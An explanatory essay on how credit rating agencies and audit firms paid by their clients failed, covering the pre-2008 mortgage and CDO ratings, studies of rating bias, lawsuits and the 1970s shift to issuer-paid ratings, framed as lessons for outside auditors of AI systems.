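# How paid certifiers failed: credit rating agencies, audit firms and the lessons for AI auditors

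## What paid certifiers do and why the public relies on them

A certifier is a firm that examines something other people cannot easily check and publishes a verdict on it. Credit rating agencies do this for bonds, grading how likely a borrower is to repay, and audit firms do it for company accounts. In both trades, the firm being examined (the client) normally pays for the verdict and has a large say in who delivers it. The people who act on the verdict, such as investors, lenders and employees, are the relying public, and they see almost nothing of the work behind it.

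The arrangement usually attracts no attention, but a few of its failures have been very large. Before 2008 the rating agencies gave AAA, their top grade, to many securities built out of risky American mortgages, and later cut a lot of them to junk. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, the Texas energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. EY approved those of Wirecard, a German payments company that admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. Developers of AI systems have recently begun to hire outside firms to examine their products, and the people who use those products, much like bond buyers in 2006, rely on a judgement that the seller paid for.

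### The problem a certificate solves

A company selling a bond knows more than the buyer about whether it can repay, because the buyer knows little beyond what the company discloses. Economists call this gap an information asymmetry. It hurts honest sellers too, because a buyer who cannot tell a sound bond from a risky one will offer the same middling price for both. The seller of the sound bond is then offered less than the bond is worth and may not sell.

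Buyers can't do much about this by themselves. A pension fund could in principle read the loan files behind a mortgage security, but there may be thousands of them, the seller holds them, and the fund has hundreds of other securities to consider. An outsider who reads the files once for all buyers saves them that work. NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, describes rating agencies as neutral experts who help investors make up for what they cannot see. An honest seller has good reason to pay such an expert, because a believable verdict raises the price, so a firm buying its own certificate is not suspicious in itself.

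### How a rating agency reaches a grade

The borrower, or issuer, gives its figures to an agency and answers questions. CI Ratings' *How the Rating Process Works* describes that agency's next steps. An analyst drafts a report and recommends a grade, and a committee of experienced analysts decides the grade by majority vote. The borrower then sees the report and may correct factual errors and remove confidential material before the agency publishes it. After publication, the analysts monitor the borrower and review the grade at set intervals.

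Grades run from AAA down through AA+, AA, AA- and so on to D. The most important cutoff is BBB- (Baa3 in Moody's notation), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024). Bonds rated BBB- or higher are "investment grade" and lower-rated bonds are "junk". S&P Global Ratings (2023) calls its grade a forward-looking opinion about a borrower's capacity and willingness to pay in full and on time, and says the grade is mainly meant to rank borrowers against each other. The agency also warns in its *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* that a rating does not guarantee payment.

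The issuer normally chooses and pays the rating agency, an arrangement known as issuer pays, which took hold in the 1970s. US rules require registered agencies to keep sales separate from ratings, and S&P Global Ratings says that its analysts may not take part in sales and that their pay does not depend on the grades they give. This separation sometimes fails, and staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, reported one such case in SEC (2025), their annual review of the agencies. A senior employee who worked in sales at a small agency told an analyst that certain ratings needed action, and the agency then called an unscheduled committee meeting to act on them. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence ratings, though it sent the employee a warning letter.

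US law does not require most borrowers to get a rating, but since 1975 it has given them a financial reason to want a good one. That year the SEC began using ratings to set how much capital brokers had to hold against the bonds they owned. To specify whose ratings counted, it designated S&P, Moody's and Fitch as "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". The SEC never defined the label and, according to the Congressional Research Service, relied on its own judgment of which firms qualified. Congress introduced formal registration in 2006.

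After the 2008 crisis Congress told federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules, and most reportedly did, but demand for ratings continued. Insurers still use them to work out how much capital they must hold, and in 2020 the Federal Reserve required an investment-grade rating from a major agency for its emergency loans to companies. The SEC staff note that the guidelines of pension and bond funds commonly require ratings from named agencies, as do some of the bond indices that index funds copy. Issuers who want to sell to these funds must therefore pay those agencies for ratings. At the end of 2023 the three large agencies accounted for 94 per cent of all outstanding ratings from registered agencies, although their share was 67 per cent in asset-backed securities, the category that includes mortgage pools.

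It is easy to mistake a rating agency's registration with the SEC for official approval of its ratings. US law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, and its staff say that registration is not a "seal of approval". Users are left to judge the quality of a rating themselves, which most cannot do.

### How an auditor reaches an opinion

A company's managers draw up its accounts and the auditor tests them. Nobody can recheck every transaction in a large company, so the audit team learns the business and works out where errors or fraud are most likely. It sets a threshold, called materiality, below which a mistake would not change a sensible reader's decisions. Then it tests samples, perhaps tracing a few hundred invoices to deliveries and payments and counting the stock in a warehouse, and looks closely at the estimates that most affect profit.

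To check the money a client holds and the debts it is owed, the auditor writes to the client's banks and some of its customers and asks what they hold or owe. They reply directly to the auditor, because a letter that passes through the client's hands is weak evidence. A partner then signs the audit opinion. A clean opinion means that the accounts present the company's position fairly in all material respects. The partner can also sign a qualified opinion, which objects to something specific, sign an adverse opinion, or decline to give one. A clean opinion offers only "reasonable assurance", so a clever enough fraud can get past an auditor who did the job properly.

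Unlike a rating, an audit is compulsory for many companies. Since the 1930s, US securities law has required companies that sell shares to the public to publish independently audited accounts, and German law requires an audit of all but small corporations. A committee of the board usually hires the auditor of a listed American company, while shareholders elect the auditor of a German one. The company pays in either case, and the audit team spends its working days with the managers whose figures it checks. Shareholders and lenders rely on the audit. Suppliers and staff may never read it, but they rely on it indirectly, because they would not be dealing with the company if the bank had withdrawn its loans.

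### Why readers seldom pay

In an October 2007 column for Fortune, Adam Lashinsky described his surprise at learning that issuers paid the rating agencies, and only if the bond sold. When he raised the conflict of interest with people in the debt business, they told him it had always worked this way. He ended by wondering why investors would not pay for impartial advice.

The usual explanation for why companies pay their own certifiers is that it is very hard to charge readers for a published verdict. An agency spends the same effort on a rating whether one fund reads it or a thousand do. Once the rating is public, or one subscriber has passed it on, everyone else can have it free, so each fund does best to wait for another to pay. The issuer has a reason to pay because it gains from every extra reader. Audits avoid the problem by taking the fee from the company's own money, so shareholders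 bear the cost in proportion to their holdings, while lenders and workers pay nothing.

Some agencies charge subscribers, which creates other conflicts of interest. The SEC staff point out that an influential subscriber may already own a bond and want an upgrade, or may be about to buy it and prefer a low grade, because low grades mean higher yields. Investors also commission private ratings, which the agency shows only to them. An insurer that will hold less capital if the grade is high has a reason to want a high grade, so charging investors does not always give the agency a client who wants an accurate rating.

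### The reputation argument

The standard argument for trusting a certifier paid by its client is that the certifier has more to lose than the client can offer. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, made this argument for auditors, and later writers still dispute it. An auditor expects years of profits from each existing client, which gives the client some power because it can leave. But an auditor who bends the rules for one client risks losing the profits from its others, who may leave if the truth comes out. DeAngelo concluded that big audit firms, having more clients, should be harder to corrupt. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, likewise treats the spread of fees over many clients as central to an auditor's private incentives. US rules apply a similar idea to rating agencies. An agency may not issue a rating at the request of a client that supplied 10 per cent or more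 of its revenue in the previous year, unless the SEC grants an exemption.

Legal scholars reached the same idea through the question of liability. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who neither committed a wrong nor profited from it but could have stopped it, such as a fraudulent company's accountants. Coffee, in *Understanding Enron*, applied the idea to auditors, securities analysts and lawyers, who, he argued, pledge their reputations to vouch for what investors cannot easily verify. His later book, also called *Gatekeepers*, describes how they build those reputations by dealing with the market repeatedly and, over many years, vouching only for statements they reasonably believe.

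The argument fits into one line. Honesty pays when

**p × V > G**

where p is the chance that somebody discovers a false certificate and traces it to the certifier, V is the future business the certifier would then lose, and G is what it gains by pleasing the client.

Suppose an audit firm with 200 partners has a client that has booked sales that never happened and will find another auditor if this one objects. The firm expects $3 million in future profit from that client (G), but a scandal would drive away other clients worth $40 million in future profit (V). If the chance of exposure (p) is 20 per cent, signing costs the firm $8 million on average, which is more than the $3 million it would keep, so it should refuse. It should refuse whenever p is above 7.5 per cent. The table changes the assumptions one at a time, and its last row shows the calculation for the partner who signs.

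| Case | p | V | p × V | G | Which pays? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The firm, as above | 20% | $40m | $8m | $3m | Refusing |
| Exposure is rare | 5% | $40m | $2m | $3m | Signing |
| Clients have few other auditors to go to | 20% | $10m | $2m | $3m | Signing |
| The partner in charge | 20% | $1.7m | $0.34m | $0.6m | Signing |

Certifiers' failures may rarely be exposed even when certificates are public, because a certificate does not guarantee an outcome. One defaulted AAA bond does not prove that the rating was wrong, since the agency never said that the chance of default was zero. A fraud found after a clean audit opinion may be one that no reasonable audit would have caught. Someone has to show that the certifier knew or should have known of the problem, often years later and from files that the certifier holds. Outsiders do not even see the grade in a private rating, and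 SEC staff think competitive pressure on agencies is more acute for these ratings as a result.

The partner's row is the one I would expect a firm's managers to lose sleep over, if the table were theirs.

Her equal share of the firm's $40 million loss is $200,000, and disgrace would cost her perhaps $1.5 million in future earnings. Losing the client would cut her pay by $600,000. She comes out ahead by signing what the firm would want her to refuse, especially if she plans to retire before anyone is likely to find out.

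Having too few or too many competitors can weaken a certifier's incentive to be strict. If only a handful of firms can audit a multinational, clients that legally need an audit cannot all leave after a scandal, so V shrinks. If there are very many firms, competition reduces the future profits that make up V, and a client that is refused approval can easily go elsewhere, which raises G. Issuers do this with ratings by asking several agencies for a provisional grade and publishing the best, which is known as rating shopping. Ho (2019), a dissertation on the market for accounting services, finds that audit quality is highest at an intermediate level of competition.

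Legal demand also weakens V. A fund whose guidelines require a rating from a named agency will keep buying bonds with that rating even if it no longer believes it. According to a review published by the CFA Institute, the law professor Frank Partnoy argues that ratings carry little information. If he is right, rules and contracts must explain much of the demand for them.

Lawsuits can partly make up for weak reputational pressure, because a certifier caught doing poor work may also have to pay damages. Coffee argues that in the 1990s the expected cost of liability fell for gatekeepers who went along with managers while the rewards rose, and that restated earnings became more common as a result. Rating agencies long escaped the liability that accountants face for errors in US share and bond registrations, because the law treated ratings as opinions protected by free speech. Congress ended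 this exemption in 2010. The three large agencies then refused to let issuers include their ratings in registration documents for asset-backed securities. This threatened to shut down the market, so the SEC waived its requirement to disclose the ratings. The waiver was still in place in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### When a certificate deserves trust

The inequality covers only a certifier who has already found the fault. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, quotes DeAngelo's definition of audit quality as the probability that the auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounts and reports it. An auditor who finds 90 per cent of frauds but reports only half of those protects the reader against 45 per cent of all frauds. So does an auditor who finds 45 per cent and reports them all, and the two look alike to outsiders.

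A layperson's trust is warranted when the certifier can find faults and has reason to report them. Few laypeople can judge either directly, but they can ask whether the certifier saw the evidence itself or took the client's word, whether outsiders can compare its past verdicts with what happened later, and whether the person who signs would suffer for a false verdict.

Audits have a better record than the famous failures suggest. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) calls the accuracy of US audit opinions extraordinarily high, even though government inspectors reported deficiencies at a rate of 46 per cent. It estimates that the market value lost around the disclosure of material restatements is about 0.025 per cent of average annual market value. But restatements reveal only the errors that somebody found. And if 97 companies in 100 kept honest books, an auditor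 who approved all the accounts without reading them would be right 97 per cent of the time. Some managers presumably keep honest books because they expect an audit, so it is hard to say how much of the accuracy is due to the auditors.

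## Credit ratings on mortgage securities before 2008

Rating agencies had spent about a century grading bonds from single borrowers when banks began bringing them securities built from thousands of home loans. The agencies graded both on the same letter scale. But the grade on a pool of loans depends heavily on how likely the borrowers are to default together, which an analyst of one company can ignore.

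### From a mortgage to a AAA bond

Between May and July 2006, the lender New Century made most of the roughly 4,500 home loans that Citigroup then bought, pooled and resold as CMLTI 2006-NC2. The loans were subprime, meaning the borrowers' credit records were too weak for the government-backed companies that buy ordinary mortgages. *The Mortgage Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, which Congress ordered on the causes of the crisis, traces this deal from the lender to the final buyers. More than a third of the borrowers owed nearly as much as their homes were worth, and many had not documented their income. More than a fifth of the loans came from California and more than a tenth from Florida, and American house prices had just peaked.

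Citigroup cut the pool into tranches, slices that take losses in a fixed order, and paid agencies to grade them. If it had instead sold every investor an equal share, each share would have been about as risky as the average loan. The table groups the deal's 16 sizable tranches by S&P's grade.

| Slices | Size | S&P's grade | Pool loss at which the group starts to lose money | Typical buyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
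| Senior | $737.0m | AAA | 22.1% | Fannie Mae, banks and funds in Europe, China and the US |
| Upper middle | $97.5m | AA+ to AA- | 11.8% | Funds, banks, a few CDOs |
| Middle | $43.6m | A+ to A- | 7.2% | Mostly CDOs |
| Lower middle | $30.2m | BBB+ to BBB- | 4.0% | Mostly CDOs |
| Junk | $24.6m | BB+ and BB | 1.4% | CDOs, an asset manager |
| First loss | $13.3m | None | 0% | Citigroup and a finance company |

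The loss column is calculated from the sizes of the slices. It leaves out surplus interest from the borrowers, which absorbed some losses before any investor lost money. Pool losses are also smaller than defaults, because the lender recovers something from each repossessed house. If it recovers half of every failed loan, 44 per cent of the pool has to fail before the AAA slices lose money. Buyers thought the AAA slices so safe that they accepted interest only 0.04 to 0.24 percentage points above the rate at which banks lent to each other. Buyers of the BBB- slice got 1.5 points above that rate.

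Few ordinary investors wanted the middle slices of mortgage deals, so banks created collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which bought these slices from many deals, pooled them and sliced the pool again. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that about 80 per cent of the typical CDO was rated AAA, although most of the securities in it had much lower ratings.

### How correlation changes the grade

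Coval, Jurek and Stafford explain the second round of slicing with an example of two bonds in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009). Each bond pays $1 but has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting and paying nothing. A bank pools the bonds and sells two $1 claims on the pool. The junior claim takes the first dollar of loss, so it fails if either bond defaults, while the senior claim fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and the junior claim 19 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

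The bank can repeat the process with the junior claim. It pools that claim with the junior claim from a second, identical pair of bonds and slices again. The new senior claim fails only if both junior claims fail, which happens 0.19 × 0.19 = 3.6 per cent of the time. It is therefore safer than the original bonds, even though it is made entirely from the riskiest claims on them.

This arithmetic assumes that the bonds fail independently. If they always fail together, the senior claim also fails 10 per cent of the time, so pooling does not reduce the risk.

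Smaller departures from independence matter too. Suppose each bond has a 37 per cent chance of failing in a housing slump, which happens one year in ten, and a 7 per cent chance in other years. Within any one year, the bonds fail independently. The average chance of failure is still 10 per cent, so someone who studies one bond at a time will notice no difference.

| Chance of failure | Independent | One slump year in ten | In the slump year itself | Always together |
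| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one bond | 10% | 10% | 37% | 10% |
| Senior claim on two bonds | 1% | 1.8% | 13.7% | 10% |
| Junior claim on two bonds | 19% | 18.2% | 60.3% | 10% |
| Senior claim on two re-pooled juniors | 3.6% | 5.3% | 36.4% | 10% |

The slump adds 0.8 points to the risk of the first senior claim and 1.7 points to that of the re-pooled one, so the same mistake about correlation causes about twice as large an error for the re-pooled claim. Both claims do much worse in the slump year itself. An analyst whose records came only from good years would estimate each bond's risk at 7 per cent and the re-pooled claim's at 1.8 per cent. In the slump, the re-pooled claim would fail about twenty times as often as estimated.

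Larger pools make the second layer even more fragile. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, in which each bond had a 5 per cent chance of default over five years. They sliced each pool, graded the slices by Fitch's historical default rates, and built a CDO from the 40 middle slices, which had earned only BBB-. The middle slice of that CDO earned AAA. When they raised the bonds' default risk to 7.5 per cent, its grade fell to the BBB range. At 10 per cent it lost half its expected payoff, while the senior slices of the original pools lost only 0.01 per cent of theirs. They chose their numbers to broadly resemble the market, so the simulation shows how errors spread but doesn't estimate the loss on any real deal.

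Citigroup's deal shows why real CDOs behaved this way. Its three BBB slices together covered pool losses from 4.0 to 7.2 per cent. A slump that pushed losses slightly above 7.2 per cent would wipe out all three, and probably the BBB slices of dozens of similar pools. A CDO holding a hundred such slices looked diversified, but all of them were exposed to the same fall in house prices. According to Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, about 75 per cent of these CDOs were built on mortgages from 2005 and 2006.

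The agencies had little data on how often mortgage securities failed together, because subprime lending on this scale was new. According to the commission, Moody's filled the gap partly by asking its own analysts how closely related they thought the securities were. All three agencies also offered their CDO models as off-the-shelf software, so a bank could try out mixtures of assets until it found one that just passed. The mixtures that passed most easily were likely to be those whose risk the model understated.

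### How many AAA grades the agencies gave, and how many lasted

Between 2000 and 2007 Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. The commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, called the firm "a Triple-A factory" (Inside Mortgage Finance, *Moody's Faulted for Chasing Market Share*, 2010). He said Moody's gave its top grade to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006, more than 30 every working day. The commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of that year's AAA mortgage securities.

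The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reached a higher figure in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) because it counted only subprime securities. It reported that the agencies cut more than 90 per cent of the AAA subprime securities from 2006 and 2007 to junk. AAA slices of mortgage-related CDOs held up no better. Merrill Lynch, one of the biggest sellers, underwrote 30 of them in 2007, and 27 had junk ratings by the following summer.

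The agencies made most of their corrections suddenly. The Center for Public Integrity reported that they gave investment-grade ratings to more than 2,000 mortgage bonds and CDOs in the first two weeks of July 2007. On 10 July, Moody's downgraded $5.2 billion of mortgage bonds and S&P put $7.35 billion on watch for a downgrade. On one day in January 2008, S&P cut or put on watch more than 8,200 ratings. Funds that could hold only investment-grade securities then had to sell those that lost that grade. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the downgrades may have done more than any other single event to set off the crisis.

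The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". Rusch notes in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report* that the members disagreed about the causes of the crisis and that four of the ten filed dissents.

Rating mortgage securities was lucrative for the agencies. The combined revenue of the three largest rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. At Moody's, revenue from rating structured products, which are securities made by pooling assets and dividing the pool into slices, grew from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006. By then it made up 44 per cent of the company's revenue, compared with 32 per cent from its traditional business of rating corporate bonds.

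Spending on analysis did not keep up with the volume of securities being rated. Gary Witt, a former managing director at Moody's, wrote in *Statement of Gary Witt* (2010) that the firm was "not allocating nearly enough resources to get the ratings right", though he did not think at the time that the ratings on mortgage CDOs were wrong. Moody's did not build a model specifically for subprime loans until late 2006, after it had rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, told senators in *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010) that his group had collected data on about 2.5 million loans for a better model, which S&P had not put into use when he left.

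### Messages about lost business

In 2005 a committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements judged the conflict of interest in structured finance no worse than in ordinary bonds, reasoning that reputation kept agencies honest in both. The committee underrated the difference between the clients. A company might sell bonds every year or two, but the banks that pooled mortgages brought new deals all the time, and a handful of them supplied much of the work. Losing one such bank cost an agency far more than losing one company, which made G larger in the reputation argument.

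The agencies' staff openly discussed the pressure to compete for deals. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a collection of hearing exhibits from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, includes a chart of documents on the subject. In a May 2004 email, an S&P employee reported losing a large deal to Moody's because S&P had asked for a thicker cushion of junior slices beneath the AAA slice. That August, a manager wrote about a meeting to adjust the criteria for property CDOs "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". In 2006, a UBS banker warned S&P that its tougher grades would kill S&P's mortgage business and might force the bank to use only Moody's and Fitch.

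Analysts also faced pressure from their managers. Barr (2010), in *Tunnel vision at Moody's and S&P*, reported Witt's testimony that managers at Moody's were so fixed on their market share against S&P that they noticed little else. Another former managing director, Eric Kolchinsky, described a firm that could not turn a deal away even when the documents arrived only days before it closed. Fortune's *Moody's and the chocolate factory* (2010) compared its analysts to workers on a speeding assembly line. Truthout's *Big Profits Drove Faulty Ratings at Moody's, S&P* summarised the Senate's evidence that analysts could be fired if they lost lucrative clients.

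Some employees knew the work was poor. In 2008, SEC examiners found a message in which an analyst complained that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk and added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it." In another message, a manager at the same agency made the same calculation as the audit partner in the earlier example, hoping that everyone would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters."

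In October 2007 Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, told his board in a memo that the market penalized quality by giving work to whichever agency required the smallest cushion against losses for a top rating. He wrote that such competition could endanger the whole financial system. Moody's had by then been competing in that market for years.

These messages establish motive. But investigators picked them from millions of pages, and we can't tell from an email about a lost deal how many ratings changed as a result, or by how much.

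### Bad models or biased judgement

Several groups of economists have tried to separate honest error from bias by comparing the grades of securities backed by similar loans. An honest agency with a bad model would make the same mistakes for every client, while a biased agency would err in its clients' favour, most of all for those who brought it the most business.

In *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010) studied what fraction of each mortgage deal received a high grade, given the riskiness of its loans. Their sample covered more than 3,000 subprime and Alt-A deals from 2001 to 2007 (Alt-A loans fall between subprime and ordinary mortgages in quality). Riskier pools had smaller AAA shares, so the grades did contain information about risk. But standards fell steadily from the start of 2005 to mid-2007, and pools of the same risk received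 larger AAA shares than they would have earlier. Deals with many low-documentation loans also did worse than their grades implied throughout the period, including the years before the market peaked, which is harder to explain by the boom.

Standards could still have declined without any pressure from clients. House prices were rising and defaults were low, so an analyst who trusted recent data would have relaxed the rating criteria.

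In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 CDOs rated by one of the top agencies. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency rated AAA with the share that its own model would have rated AAA. The published AAA share was larger on average, by about 12 per cent of the deal. The adjustments were largest where the model had allowed the smallest AAA share, which is where a client would have most wanted help. The agency later downgraded the CDOs with the largest adjustments more severely than the rest. That should not have happened if the adjustments reflected relevant information that the model lacked, which would have been a legitimate reason to override it. Griffin and Tang also found that 91.2 per cent of the AAA-rated CDOs issued before April 2007 met only the agency's default standard for AA.

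The model's results were too favorable, and the agency's staff then made them even more favorable by hand.

*Are All Ratings Created Equal* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) tested whether valuable clients got better grades by comparing slices with the same grade from large and small issuers. If the grades meant the same thing, investors should have demanded the same yield on both. In the boom years of 2004 to 2006 they demanded a higher yield on the slices that large issuers sold, which suggests that they suspected inflated grades. The prices of those slices later fell further, so their suspicion was justified.

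Large issuers may have had worse loans in ways that neither the agencies nor the economists could observe. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, dealt with part of this problem by comparing the same issuer's deals across agencies, so a general weakness in its loans could not explain their findings. Using more than 6,500 ratings by S&P, Moody's and Fitch, they found that agencies gave better grades to issuers that brought them more business. The effect was larger for very complex deals and during the boom. The larger effect for complex deals is consistent with bias, since a lenient grade is harder to detect when few outsiders understand the deal.

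That design does not rule out the possibility that an issuer sends more business to an agency because the agency honestly takes a more favorable view of its loans. Business and good grades would then go together without any corruption. Issuers did shop around, and Benmelech and Dlugosz found that slices graded by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, which is what rating shopping would produce. The public is no better off if the analyst who gave the grade was sincere, because it still sees the most optimistic grade.

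Investors used less independent judgement than the yields in the study of large issuers suggest. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2011), in *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market*, found that prices followed ratings closely even after they allowed for the details of the loans. The part of a rating that the loan details did not explain was a much poorer guide to defaults than to prices. Buyers knew something was wrong with large issuers' securities, but they still paid more for higher ratings.

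### Did everyone misjudge house prices?

The agencies have replied that they made the same mistake as nearly everyone else. Nicolas Weill, who led Moody's monitoring of mortgage securities in 2007, told the commission that early that year the firm believed the securities carried enough protection (*Testimony of Nicolas Weill*, 2010). McDaniel made a related argument at the same hearing, saying that the bad results of 2006 and 2007 had not spread beyond housing.

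A fair amount of evidence suggests that banks underestimated the risk of mortgage securities. The banks that built CDOs kept enormous quantities of the senior slices and took huge losses on them, which they would hardly have done if they had thought the slices worthless. In *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008) reviewed what Wall Street analysts had written before the crash. In 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers estimated that a subprime pool would lose about 17 per cent if house prices fell by 5 per cent a year for three years. That was a decent forecast of the damage, but they gave such a fall in prices a probability of 5 per cent.

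Someone who shared Lehman's optimism about house prices should still have thought the BBB- slice of Citigroup's deal much riskier than its grade. Lehman's analysts gave a 15 per cent chance to flat prices for three years, in which case the pool would lose about 11 per cent. Together with their slump scenario, this implied a one-in-five chance of losses of 11 per cent or more. The BBB- slice was gone once losses reached 5.3 per cent, or roughly 10 per cent if surplus interest absorbed the first five points, which is a guess. In Fitch's own records, company bonds graded BBB- had a 7 per cent chance of default over ten years. The comparison is rough because the pools were not identical, but the gap is wide.

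The agencies knew how much their ratings depended on house prices. In March 2007 First Pacific Advisors, an investment firm, asked Fitch what drove its mortgage model, and Fitch named borrowers' credit scores and steadily rising house prices. When the investors asked what would happen if prices fell by 1 or 2 per cent for an extended period, Fitch said the model would break down completely and the damage might reach the AA or AAA slices. An agency can warn readers that a AAA grade would not survive a slump without predicting one. The agencies also have a weak defence in saying that everyone agreed the securities were safe, because some banks, investors and regulators believed this only because the agencies had said so.

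A shared error about house prices also cannot explain why the agencies treated some clients more favorably than others. McDaniel's claim that the trouble was limited to housing is doubtful. Moody's had rated at least 103 CDOs, worth $55 billion, that held securities issued by small banks, insurers and property trusts, and Truthout's *Moody's bungled ratings on community bank bonds too* reported that many had become virtually worthless. Some of those banks failed because of the housing bust, so the example does not disprove his claim.

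The best defence of the ratings is that investors eventually lost little on AAA securities. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, added up the payments on private mortgage securities and found that those rated AAA had lost 2.3 per cent on average by 2013, with the subprime ones doing particularly well. They called the misrating of AAA securities modest and doubted that bad ratings were a major factor in the crisis. Most AAA subprime bonds were downgraded to junk but then paid nearly everything they owed, because the downgrades were forecasts made during the panic and were too pessimistic. Rescues and very low interest rates also helped borrowers.

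A loss of 2.3 per cent is still large for a AAA bond. In Fitch's records, the ten-year default rate for AAA company bonds was 0.19 per cent. If a default costs half the bond's value, the expected loss is about 0.1 per cent, less than a twentieth of the actual loss.

Ospina and Uhlig also looked only at the first round of slicing. Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012), in *Collateral Damage*, estimated that CDOs built from such securities would lose about $420 billion of the $641 billion originally invested. On this evidence, the AAA grades on securities backed directly by mortgage pools were too high but a tolerable guide, while those on the CDOs built from them were close to useless. Coval and colleagues' simulation had shown the same contrast: an error that ruined the second-round slices barely affected the senior slices from the first round.

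### Lawsuits and settlements

When investors sued, the agencies argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protected their ratings as it protects newspaper editorials. In September 2009 Judge Shira Scheindlin in New York rejected this defence in a case over Cheyne Finance, an investment vehicle that had also bought a slice of the Citigroup deal. She ruled that Cheyne's ratings did not get the protection given to public speech, because the agencies had supplied them only to a select group of investors. The agencies settled in 2013 on undisclosed terms, before the case reached a jury.

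Other claimants had mixed results. A group of Ohio public pension funds that had lost $457 million sued the three agencies, but a federal appeals court threw out the case in 2012, holding that a rating is a prediction and not a statement of fact. CalPERS, the California public employees' fund, had invested $1.3 billion in Cheyne and two similar vehicles. A state appeals court let the fund's claim proceed, and CalPERS received $125 million from S&P in 2015 and $130 million from Moody's in 2016.

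When the US Justice Department sued S&P in February 2013, it avoided the free-speech problem by alleging that S&P had defrauded investors by promising that business interests did not affect its ratings when they did. The department did not have to prove that the ratings were wrong. S&P replied that its statements about independence were puffery, the legal term for boasts too vague for a sensible person to rely on. Judge David Carter rejected that argument in July 2013. Had he accepted it, investors would have had no legal remedy when a certifier lied about its independence, the quality that made its certificates worth buying.

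S&P settled in February 2015 for $1.375 billion, split equally between the federal government and a group of 19 states and the District of Columbia. The company did not admit breaking the law, but it acknowledged in a signed statement of facts that the effect on its relations with issuers had influenced its decisions about when to update its CDO model.

Moody's settled for $864 million in January 2017, also without admitting that it had broken the law. It acknowledged that it had graded some securities by a more lenient standard than the one it published, and had not told the public. The payment came about ten years after the ratings and was slightly less than the $887 million Moody's earned from structured products in 2006 alone. Neither settlement required any individual to pay.

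## Who has paid for bond ratings since the 1970s

Company bonds are a better test of whether issuers' fees inflate ratings than mortgage securities, because so much else about mortgage securities was unusual. For about sixty years, readers paid for the agencies' ratings of company bonds. Then, within a few years, the agencies switched to charging the companies.

### From selling manuals to charging issuers

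In 1909 John Moody published a manual of grades for American railroad bonds and sold it to investors. Three other publishers had copied him by 1924 (White 2013, *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*). Companies then disclosed little about themselves, so investors had good reason to buy the books. In 1936 federal regulators barred banks from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. The rule guaranteed the publishers some readers and meant that a company needed a good grade to sell bonds to a bank.

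Rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers in the late 1960s and early 1970s. White writes that nobody has thoroughly explored the reasons, but he thinks two are likely. Cheap photocopying let investors share a rating manual that only one of them had bought. Issuers also now depended on ratings to sell bonds to banks and insurers, so the agencies could expect them to pay.

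People noticed the conflict of interest at once. In 1968 a New York Times reporter asked an S&P vice president whether charging cities for rating their bonds might create one, and he said it would not.

For about thirty years he seemed to be right. White knows of no noticeable case in the 1980s or 1990s of an agency giving in to an issuer, and he cites research suggesting that standards, if anything, got tougher. In slides for Competition Policy International, he attributes this to the agencies' concern for their reputations and the large number of issuers. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) reports that in 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value. On a $500 million bond, that is at most about $212,000, or roughly 0.01% of S&P's ratings revenue a few years later, so an agency could afford to lose such a client. But a small,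 widespread bias in issuers' favour would not have caused a scandal either, and finding one requires comparing ratings.

### The four years when only Moody's charged issuers

Moody's began charging companies to rate their bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of company bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, its ratings were lower than Moody's for the same bonds. Afterward, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. An improving economy can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

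S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. The increase cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which Jiang and colleagues valued at $51,000 a year per bond in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only on bonds that probably brought higher fees or came from weaker borrowers, who had the most to gain from a better rating.

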